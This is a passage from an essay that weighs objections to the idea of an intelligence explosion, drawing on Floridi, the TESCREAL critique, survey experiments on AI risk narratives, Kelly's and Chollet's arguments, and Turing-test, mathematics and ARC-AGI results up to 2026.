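Floridi used to cite the Turing test as evidence that AI was getting no closer to intelligence. In July 2013 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, said that many people in AI expected a computer to pass the test within five years. In 2015 Floridi, a former judge of the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition, offered to bet that no program would win its gold medal before 16 July 2018. If one did, he promised to eat a plateful of aubergine, which he hates.

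In 2022 Floridi called the Turing test a very low bar that no AI had ever got over, and complained that all programs kept failing in the same way, with tricks from the 1960s. He compared it to a driving test, because someone who fails is not a safe driver, but someone who passes may not be safe either.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen released their own test in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports that they used Turing's original arrangement, which is harder for the machine than a one-to-one chat because the judge can compare it directly with a person. Each judge exchanged text messages with a human and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then decided which was the human. The participants, 126 students and 158 people recruited online, produced 1,023 usable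 games.

The researchers told some of the language models to write in the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They gave the others some background information and told them little more than to convince the judge that they were human. The researchers also included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges could recognise a weak opponent. A judge who guessed at random would choose the machine half the time.

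| System | Persona? | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, judges chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of fifteen minutes each. Judges took the newer GPT-5 for the human in 59.3% of its games, according to Particle News' *Study finds GPT-4.5 can be mistaken for a human*. A much smaller Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), had a similar outcome. The researchers expected the model to make mistakes with the local language and culture, but the judges' final verdicts in 36 games were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

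Floridi therefore won his bet but misjudged how long the Turing test would remain a useful guide to AI. In 2022 he offered it as a guide "for any realistically foreseeable future", but it served as one for only about three years.

He was right that passing the test proves little. In the experiment, GPT-4o scored no better than ELIZA, although it could write computer programs and ELIZA could do little more than rephrase people's own words. A test that can't separate those two is a poor measure of the abilities that AI research requires. Most judges made small talk, and only 12% of the games included questions about knowledge or reasoning. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and that the models won by making the sort of mistakes people make. A machine can help to improve AI without seeming human.

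### Proofs and algorithms in 2026

Mathematics is a better test because sounding human does not make a proof correct. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with Claude. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

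The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A result from the previous month is closer to the work of improving AI, because it concerns the design of algorithms. The problem called 3-SAT is to decide whether any set of answers to *n* yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 variables. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent, but according to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science relied on, no method could bring the worst-case running time below 2<sup>*cn*</sup>, for some fixed number *c* greater than zero.

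Anthropic refuted the hypothesis in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The o(*n*) in the title means that the exponent shrinks toward zero as a fraction of *n* as *n* grows, so for any positive *c*, however small, the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) how OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, with a machine-checked proof, and how researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

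"Eventually" could mean only for enormous problems, so the algorithm may have no practical use. Neither result made any AI system better, but they matter here because of the abilities involved. Finding new algorithms is part of designing AI, and a model did it on a problem where a central hypothesis ruled out such an algorithm. Braga and Logan could cite Alpöge's guidance to support their view that people and AI work best together, but a model working alone produced the core of the 3-SAT algorithm.

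Floridi's theory explains part of this. A proof checker is an excellent example of what he calls an envelope, an environment fitted to what a machine can do. Lean checks each step by its form alone, so a machine can learn whether it has succeeded without anyone interpreting the symbols. But his idea that memory outperforms intelligence fits less well, because no proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a machine to remember.

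Floridi gives a better analogy in a 2025 interview with Public Seminar. A machine assembles a million-piece puzzle of Raphael's *The School of Athens* behind a transparent screen. All the pieces are white on the machine's side, so it is only matching shapes. A person watching from the other side sees figures and sky appear and assumes the machine recognises them too.

A computer could plausibly solve a jigsaw by checking every pair of pieces, since a million pieces make about 500 billion pairs. But if a proof has ten reasonable moves at each step, a hundred steps allow 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer can try them all, so a system that finds long proofs must be very good at telling promising moves from useless ones. The pieces of a jigsaw also come from a finished picture, whereas nobody knew beforehand that a proof of the Riemann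 hypothesis existed.

Many mathematicians would call a good sense of which moves are promising a kind of understanding, while Floridi would presumably call it statistical pattern recognition. He wrote in 2022 that if processing data quickly and effectively counts as thinking, the debate is merely linguistic. That seems right, but it also means we can't predict what the machine will be able to do next from which word we choose.

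### What Floridi now concedes

In the Public Seminar interview, Floridi said Searle was "absolutely right" that computers are syntactic engines. He applied this to every form of AI, which brings him closer to the AItheists than he was in 2022. But he drew a different lesson from it, as he thinks people will remember our age for discovering how much syntax can do where we had thought only semantics would work.

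This is a large concession, because Searle's argument worries people who expect a machine without understanding to reach a limit, and Floridi is saying that the limit is not where we thought. He also insists that you can't infer how a machine works from its results, just as you can't tell from clean dishes who washed them. By the same reasoning, you can't conclude from how a machine works that its results will be poor.

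Floridi's more recent remarks are consistent with this view. In *Luciano Floridi*, an interview for the Argentine newspaper Perfil, Fontevecchia (2026) summarises his view that AI acts and produces effects without understanding anything. In November, in Italpress' *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa"* (2026), Floridi called AI an extremely powerful tool and said we ought to have a "good fear" of it. He considers the real fears to be about who controls what, the data and the environment.

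Calling AI a tool doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion either. A company could use a tool to build a better tool, and use that one to build the next, with people choosing the goals throughout. For Floridi's theory to count against this, he would have to name a part of AI design that a machine can't do without understanding. Inventing fundamentally new algorithms would have been a reasonable candidate until October 2026.

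## Is belief in the singularity a religion that distracts from present harms?

Floridi also objects that belief in the singularity works like a religion and draws attention away from poverty, climate change and the harm that AI already does. In 2022 he wrote that he used to find Singularitarianism merely funny, like wearing a tinfoil hat, but had come to think it "irresponsibly distracting".

### Myth in the strict sense

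People who call the singularity a myth often mean only that it is false. The writer Kevin Kelly, for example, disputes its assumptions about intelligence. In a stricter sense, a myth is a story that tells a community where the world came from or where it is heading, and how to live in the meantime.

Floridi sees in Singularitarianism a story of good fighting evil, an approaching end, a demand to act before it is too late, and a hope of salvation. He writes that this story, combined with people's reasonable worries about jobs and crime, becomes "a digital opiate for the masses".

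The French computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia (2017), in *Le mythe de la Singularité*, asked whether we should fear AI. He compared belief in the singularity to the monotheistic religions and their promise of a better world, according to an approving blog post by Ben-Ari (2017), *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers*. Scholars of religion call the wider movement "Apocalyptic AI" and describe how popular writers on robotics and AI gave apocalyptic religious ideas a scientific gloss in the late twentieth century.

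The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in a 2024 paper that traces the ideas to particular movements and donors. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to re-engineer human beings with technology, and longtermists give great weight to people who might live in the far future. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that twentieth-century atheists missed the hope religion had offered, so they invented a heaven that people could build themselves. Those who die too early can have their bodies frozen and hope for resurrection. In Torres's account, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, takes the place of God, or of a demon if it turns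 on its makers.

Gebru and Torres also argue that the whole bundle descends, through transhumanism, from the eugenics movement. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. DAIR, Gebru's research institute, writes in *The TESCREAL Bundle* that racism, ableism and other eugenicist attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups.

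### What the resemblance can settle

A theory can resemble scripture and still be true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun in a single, extremely dense state. Fred Hoyle, who named the theory the "Big Bang", disliked it partly because it resembled Genesis. But in 1965 two radio astronomers reported faint radiation coming from every part of the sky. Lemaître's kind of universe would produce such radiation, while Hoyle's rival theory struggled to explain it.

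Floridi's list of ingredients also fits the campaign against climate change, which has villains, an approaching catastrophe and a call to act before it is too late. The novelist Michael Crichton told a San Francisco audience in 2003 that environmentalism had become a religion. Floridi calls climate change "our biggest existential threat", so he presumably thinks a belief can have these ingredients and still be correct.

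In a Social Science Research Council outline of apocalyptic stories, the typical plot ends in utopia, which is a heavenly kingdom in religious versions and a society without scarcity in technological ones. The outline's example of a last-minute rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid. Yet asteroids do hit the Earth, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

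Another weakness of the TESCREAL argument is that people can worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism or Extropianism, as *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in Asterisk, points out. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2024) still thinks the longtermist case is valid but now prefers to leave it out of public debate. He argues that if AI could kill everyone within years, people have enough reason to care without considering those not yet born.

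If Gebru and Torres are right about the donors, their argument is a reason to think advanced AI is more likely. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. According to this summary, they estimate that current and former billionaires have given tens of billions of dollars to these movements, and argue that this has motivated much of the funding for AGI. Most people who expect the Second Coming don't think they can build it, but people who expect superintelligence can pay for chips and researchers, so their belief may help to bring it about.

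The comparison with religion does help identify bias. Floridi notes that 2029, Kurzweil's date for true AI, comes just after Kurzweil's eightieth birthday. Kurzweil also expects the singularity to give people power over their own mortality, so he has an unusually strong reason to hope for an early date. His prediction could still be right, but his confidence in it should count for less than the data he offers.

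Self-selection creates a similar problem in polls of whole groups. People who are already convinced that superintelligence is dangerous are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a poll of that field partly measures who chose to join it. The same is true of a poll of any field that people entered because they thought such fears were silly.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Floridi calls the singularity a "rich-world preoccupation". He answers people who speculate about it with 2019 figures from UNICEF and the World Health Organization showing that 2.2 billion people had no safely managed drinking water and 4.2 billion had no safely managed sanitation. These figures are a good reason for anyone who thinks superintelligence will never come to rank water above it, but they don't show that access to water would improve if philosophers stopped discussing superintelligence.

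The distraction argument is a causal claim that attention to superintelligence takes time, money or concern that would otherwise have gone to poverty, the climate or AI's existing harms. Torres gives some evidence of this in Truthdig. A former effective altruist told Vox that the movement's leaders had tested a scoring system for members, which added points for work on AGI safety and subtracted them for work on global poverty or climate change. If this is true, AGI safety was competing directly with the other causes for talented people, though within a single movement.

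Häggström describes two ways in which attention to AI risks might work. The total amount of attention may be fixed, so that more for one risk means less for the others, or alarm about one risk may make people take the whole subject more seriously, so that the total grows. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month on AI's dangers, 20 of them about extinction. If the number about extinction rises to 50 and the total stays the same, articles on other harms fall from 80 to 50. If the total doubles and 80 articles are about extinction, those on other harms rise to 120. These numbers are invented, and we need evidence to know which case is closer to the truth.

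Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives have this effect in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with opening sentences, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing consistent across groups.

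Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of AI's immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect of the existential headlines | Adjusted P |
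|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect so large. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce a few small P-values by chance, so they adjusted the values upwards. Only the first effect has an adjusted P-value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

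The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point in both studies that used the five-point scale. But in the third study, people in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

The exception is the impact rating in the second study, where people who had read about extinction thought the immediate harms would matter less. This result just misses the threshold, and the larger third study found nothing similar. The third study wasn't an exact repeat, though, because it had no British participants and asked each person to rate every outcome rather than one of each kind. I still think the result is probably due to chance, but it is the only one in the data that might support the distraction claim.

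These experiments measured opinions a few minutes after people had read a few headlines, so they provide little evidence about effects on funding or legislation. Survey respondents can rate every risk as high, but parliaments and research funders have to divide limited time and money. Lobbyists or donors could also influence funding or legislation without changing public concern, and years of alarming coverage might have effects that five headlines don't. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes made the limited claim that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" displacing alertness to present problems.

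Häggström discusses two earlier studies. The one closer to the question of resources, by Erich Grunewald, found that several measures of the attention and resources going to AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after two open letters that spring drew news coverage to the risk of extinction from AI. GPT-4 was also released that spring and could have raised interest in everything to do with AI, so the letters may not have caused the increase, but the figures are hard to reconcile with a fixed pool of attention and resources. In the other study, an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to work on problems in AI ethics.

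These results all compare one worry about AI with another, so they don't test Floridi's larger claim that concern about superintelligence takes attention from poverty and the climate.

Talk of extinction may also have too little effect on the public to distract it much from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such talk has failed to mobilise people in a lasting way, partly because they avoid thinking about death and misjudge exponential growth. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. If they are right, even campaigners who most fear superintelligence have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

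### How the two camps formed

The distraction argument has helped divide researchers who might have been allies. People in AI ethics mostly study existing problems such as bias, deepfakes and privacy, while people in AI safety mostly study how to keep control of systems much more capable than today's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson joked in 2022 that the two groups "despise each other", like the rival Judean fronts in Monty Python.

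Häggström, who places himself mainly on the safety side, expected each group to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such demands came overwhelmingly from the AI ethics side. He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, unfairly. They quoted Hinton as saying that he considered machines replacing us a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but left out his next point, that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed urgent attention.

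Häggström then does something similar to what he criticises. He suggests that some ethicists dismiss the danger because they have joked about the Terminator too often, or because their politics leads them to see every problem as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. He labels this speculation and gives his arguments for the danger first. But explaining someone's doubts about superintelligence by their psychology is no better as evidence than explaining someone else's belief in it as religious.

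Floridi and Bostrom came to represent the two sides partly because other people often paired them. Simeone (2022), in *Unknown Future, Repeated Present*, traces this to Searle's joint review of their books in 2014 and to articles such as one in WIRED Italy in 2017, which presented them as the two poles of expert opinion. She argues that Bostrom tells a sudden and spectacular story, at one point imagining machines displacing humanity "over the course of an hour or two", while Floridi's story is about what the environmental writer Rob Nixon calls slow violence, harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, often among people whom richer countries ignore.

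This explains why Bostrom's scenario gets more attention than a polluted river. Simeone is less convincing when she writes that logical possibility is enough for Bostrom. She quotes him as saying that refusing to give probabilities would only hide the uncertainty, and someone satisfied with logical possibility wouldn't need probabilities. Pairing Bostrom with Floridi also leaves out many of the positions between theirs. An intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it could take many months, and a person could expect one while spending their working life on the problems Floridi raises.

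### Who profits from belief, and who from doubt?

Floridi advises against asking people whether something is possible when they have "abundant financial reasons" to say yes. He was writing about Eric Schmidt's Turing test forecast, and in the same article he disclosed that he had sat on a Google advisory council. Grba (2025) likewise writes that speculation about AGI and the singularity fuels corporate rhetoric. A company that seems close to building a godlike machine can attract investors, and if it also talks about safety, it can look responsible. Jaiswal explains that Gebru and Torres think this lets companies avoid answering for the harm their products already do.

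Companies can also profit from doubt. From the 1950s tobacco companies defended their sales by insisting that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled, and fossil-fuel companies later did the same with global warming. A company that wanted to avoid regulation of AI could tell the public that superintelligence was science fiction. By 2018 both Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had publicly expressed scepticism about superintelligence, though that doesn't prove they were insincere. Schmidt's views are hard to explain by his employer's interests alone, because he was optimistic about the Turing test and sceptical about superintelligence while working for the same company.

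Academics who lived through cuts to AI funding had a professional interest in keeping their distance from grand predictions, whatever they thought of the arguments. In 1973, for example, the Lighthill report criticised the field for failing to keep its promises, and the British Science Research Council sharply cut its funding for AI.

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) discusses a case in which interests led people to ignore a sound warning. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for its booster rockets, argued for hours that the cold made it too dangerous to fly. NASA officials objected to this advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. Price concludes that decision-makers should disregard attacks on the motives of people who give warnings, unless the attacks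 bear on their credibility. He criticises a 2023 editorial in Nature for suggesting that fears of an all-powerful AI helped technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

The parallel is imperfect, as Price accepts. Thiokol's engineers had designed the part that failed and had predicted the failure six months earlier, whereas nobody has built a superintelligence. Also, many of the people warning about AI run the companies developing it.

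That became a political issue in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Musk supported him. In November Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also wanted companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

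Nature's editors suspected that talk of powerful AI helped companies escape regulation, while Sacks suspected that companies used it to bring regulation about. Companies could want both, with light rules for themselves and heavy ones for their rivals, but then the accusation depends on the details of the rules. Outside testing costs a small company a larger share of its income, so a law that applied to everyone would favour Anthropic. The waiting period, however, would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would interrupt the loop that Good described.

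## Is intelligence the kind of thing that can explode?

Most of the objections so far concern how likely superintelligence is or the motives of people who expect it. Two essays from 2017 attack the concept of intelligence behind it. If intelligence isn't a single quantity, it is unclear what would explode, and if it belongs to whole civilisations, no machine could multiply it by redesigning itself.

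### Kelly's five heresies

Kevin Kelly (2017), a founding editor of Wired, listed five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and replaced them with five "heresies" that he thought had better evidence. He argued that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing, and that neither people nor AIs have general-purpose minds. He expected cost to limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials. He also argued that no dimension of intelligence is infinite and that intelligence is only one factor in progress.

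For the first, Kelly asks us to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. Nobody can do it, because animals are good at different kinds of thinking. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but we don't call squirrels superhuman. Kelly thinks AI will add hundreds of new kinds of mind, each better than ours in some ways and worse in others. He compares this to the Cambrian explosion, when many new forms of animal appeared, rather than to a nuclear explosion.

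He is right that intelligence has many dimensions, but "smarter than humans" can still mean something. Athletic ability has no single scale either, yet someone who beats you in all ten events of the decathlon is clearly the better decathlete. Good's definition similarly requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and we could check the activities one at a time.

Kelly doubts that any one machine will manage this. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun and outlift us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. That is a fair objection to Good's ultraintelligent machine. An intelligence explosion requires much less, because AI only has to improve at the tasks involved in AI research, such as writing code, designing experiments and deciding what to try next. It could remain bad at unrelated tasks, and different systems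 could do different parts of the research.

Kelly's point does matter if those abilities improve unevenly. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper that also rejects the single scale, warns against judging a system's general ability from one kind of task. For example, a system that makes a silly mistake may still have outstanding general intelligence, and one with a high IQ score may lack broad abilities. A model might write excellent code but choose research projects badly, which could hold back the whole loop.

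Kelly's second heresy may help Good's argument. He says every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't match specialists. If so, a company could build a specialist in AI research. Trade-offs also matter most when resources are fixed. A modern phone is both a camera and a calculator, yet it takes better pictures than a cheap digital camera from 1998 and calculates faster than a pocket calculator from the same year.

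Kelly's third heresy concerns the principle that any general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, which he points out is true only with unlimited time and memory. In practice, it matters what the computer is made of, and he predicts that only something very like brain tissue will think in a very human way at a reasonable cost. But an AI doesn't need to think like a human to do AI research, and Kelly himself calls the alienness of AI its chief asset.

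His fourth heresy is that intelligence must have limits because everything physical does, and he asks why the limit couldn't be us. But a finite limit can still be far above human intelligence. The human brain would be a surprising place for it, since the brain had to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal.

Kelly also found "zero evidence" that AI was growing exponentially, however one measured it. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that no measure of intelligence exists. Some useful quantities have since grown very fast. According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in 2023 could complete only AI research tasks that take human experts a few seconds, while those of 2026 complete tasks that take experts hours or days. Going from ten seconds to ten hours is almost twelve doublings. That doesn't mean AI became twelve doublings more intelligent, because, as Kelly says,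 there is no measure of intelligence. But research ability could still explode without one.

Kelly's best evidence came from Kurzweil. When Kelly asked him for signs of exponential AI, Kurzweil answered that AI improves one level at a time and that each level takes exponentially more computation and complexity than the last. Kelly called this almost the opposite of an explosion. Whether he is right depends on how much each new level adds to the research effort, which is the question of diminishing returns.

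In his last and most persuasive heresy, Kelly rejects "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a collider to learn what happens to subatomic particles, and someone studying ageing has to wait for cells to age. He applies this to AI too, since inventing a better kind of mind takes experiments, data and failed attempts. AI researchers can at least run most of their experiments on computers, but those experiments use scarce chips and some take months.

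Kelly ends by admitting he could be wrong. He puts the chance of some kind of singularity above zero and supports work on making AI friendly, but he thinks an event this unlikely shouldn't guide policy, just as the risk of an asteroid strike shouldn't guide city planning.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras and was then at Google, was less cautious. He called his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". That December, Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He tested only whether Chollet's arguments were valid, and said he was not trying to make the whole case for an explosion.

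Chollet started from the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats chance when you average over every possible problem. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that humans are specialised in being human, just as octopuses are in being octopuses, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

Yudkowsky replied that "every possible problem" includes worlds with no patterns, where seeing a thousand heads in a row wouldn't help you predict the next toss. Our world does have patterns, so some methods work on a much wider range of problems than others, which he illustrated with coins.

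Suppose one method always gives heads a probability of 73%. That is exactly right for a coin with that bias but far off for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. A more general method, Laplace's rule of succession, bases its prediction on earlier tosses. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). If 200 tosses of the first coin produce 146 heads, the rule gives 147/202, or 72.8%. If 200 tosses of the second produce 14 heads, it gives 15/202, or 7.4%. The rule is then nearly as accurate as the fixed prediction on the first coin and much more accurate on the second.

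People are even more general. Someone who sees the sequence heads, tails, tails repeated will soon predict each toss, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-third chance of heads. Yudkowsky has the much stronger argument in this exchange, because the theorem rules out a mind that is good at every conceivable task, and AI research doesn't require one.

Chollet also argued that a mind depends on its surroundings. Children who grow up without human company never fully acquire language. He compared improving the brain alone to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt, which doesn't raise output if the other stages stay the same.

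Yudkowsky accepted that every mind needs some experience, but said this doesn't show that a mind needs a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games, surpassed the best players after three days of playing itself. As for the children, human company was always present as the brain evolved, so natural selection didn't favor brains that could develop without it.

Chollet has a stronger case on this point than Yudkowsky allows. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a more general system couldn't teach itself scientific investigation in a similar way, but science has no rules for deciding a winner, and its answers have to come from experiments. Chollet's conveyor belt illustrates well what could happen if AI researchers got faster but their experiments didn't.

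He also argued that if brainpower were what mattered, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else had thought impossible and gain extraordinary power, which he said they don't. Yudkowsky quoted Scott Aaronson's reply: "von Neumann? Newton? Einstein?" Yudkowsky himself answered that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that Einstein's was not 100 times larger than average or 10,000 times faster. You couldn't have predicted the Moon landings from studying the cleverest chimpanzee, he argued, so we can't infer from the cleverest human what a very different mind could do.

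Yudkowsky is right about that, and there is a simpler reason why geniuses don't improve themselves explosively. Von Neumann could not edit his own brain or make a thousand copies of himself, the way an AI company can edit and copy its models.

Chollet's most original claim was that inventions come from civilisation rather than from individual brains. Billions of people have built up books, mathematics, computers and the internet over thousands of years, and he argued that no single person could design an AI system greater than themselves. He thought a superhuman AI would likewise contribute to civilisation but be unable to build its own successor alone.

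Yudkowsky answered by citing a chess match in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with help from four chess masters. He took this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, partly because speech is slow. But a crowd can divide up very little of the work in a chess game, because it has to choose one move at a time. Science is easier to divide because thousands of people can study different questions and use each other's results, which is why no single genius has ever matched the combined work of all physicists.

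A better reply is that AI doesn't have to work alone. It can read what civilisation has written, and many copies can run at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level at AI research, at running costs like today's, one leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. If invention depends on large populations, a company could run one. A million copies of one model might share blind spots, so they could achieve far less than a million different people. Chollet's point is therefore still a reason to ask how well AI systems work together, but it no longer shows that an explosion is impossible.

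Chollet also said that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling. He imagined AI researchers thinking 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, and guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50. That is only a guess, but Chollet's claim would require a factor close to one.

Chollet's last argument was that many systems already improve themselves, and none has exploded. Robots help make better robots, empires use their armies to conquer more land, and investors reinvest their profits. Bottlenecks and opposition always slow such systems down. Science is the closest comparison to self-improving AI, and he judged its progress to be linear. Physicists, for example, achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before.

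Chollet denied that any complex real-world system grows by a constant percentage. Yudkowsky replied that world economic output has grown this way. One of Chollet's own examples also contradicts his claim, because reinvested money earning 5% a year doubles about every 14 years. But an economy that grows by 3% every year always takes about 23 years to double, so steady exponential growth is not an explosion. Yudkowsky's example refutes Chollet's general rule without showing that AI progress would accelerate.

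Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had not sped up, which he blamed on bureaucracy and the need to teach every new human from scratch. The first explanation is hard to test, but the second identifies a real difference between human and AI researchers. A discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists, whereas a discovery that halves the cost of running an AI researcher lets a company run twice as many. We therefore can't predict from the history of science alone how a loop of AI researchers improving AI would behave, though that history suggests they would find their problems getting harder.

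### Chollet's tests since 2017

Chollet is now best known for testing a kind of ability that he had said doesn't exist. In 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. His foundation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition is compatible with "no free lunch", because humans can't learn everything either, but not with the idea that specialisation makes general intelligence meaningless.

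Chollet has repeatedly had to update his views as AI systems improved. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, or 87.5% with far more computing power. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes him as calling this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities". A harder version of the test was supposed to remain difficult for longer. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists o3 at 3.0% in May 2025, a score too low to mean much, but by November 2026 GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

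The third version consists of small video games with no instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the controls, the rules and even the aim. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for each level depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a typical successful human. The ratio is squared, so an AI system that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. At least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on first sight.

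When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. ARC Prize gave them all the same short prompt and no tools. In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

That month OpenAI argued in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that the official setup had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol by discarding its hidden reasoning between moves and cutting off the earlier part of long games. In September ARC Prize began to report two scores, one for each of two setups. The Standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations, as the developer's own products do.

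| Date in 2026 | Model | Official or Standard setup | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from two 2026 pieces by Zvi Mowshowitz. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's figures, and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the Standard setup. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the setup.

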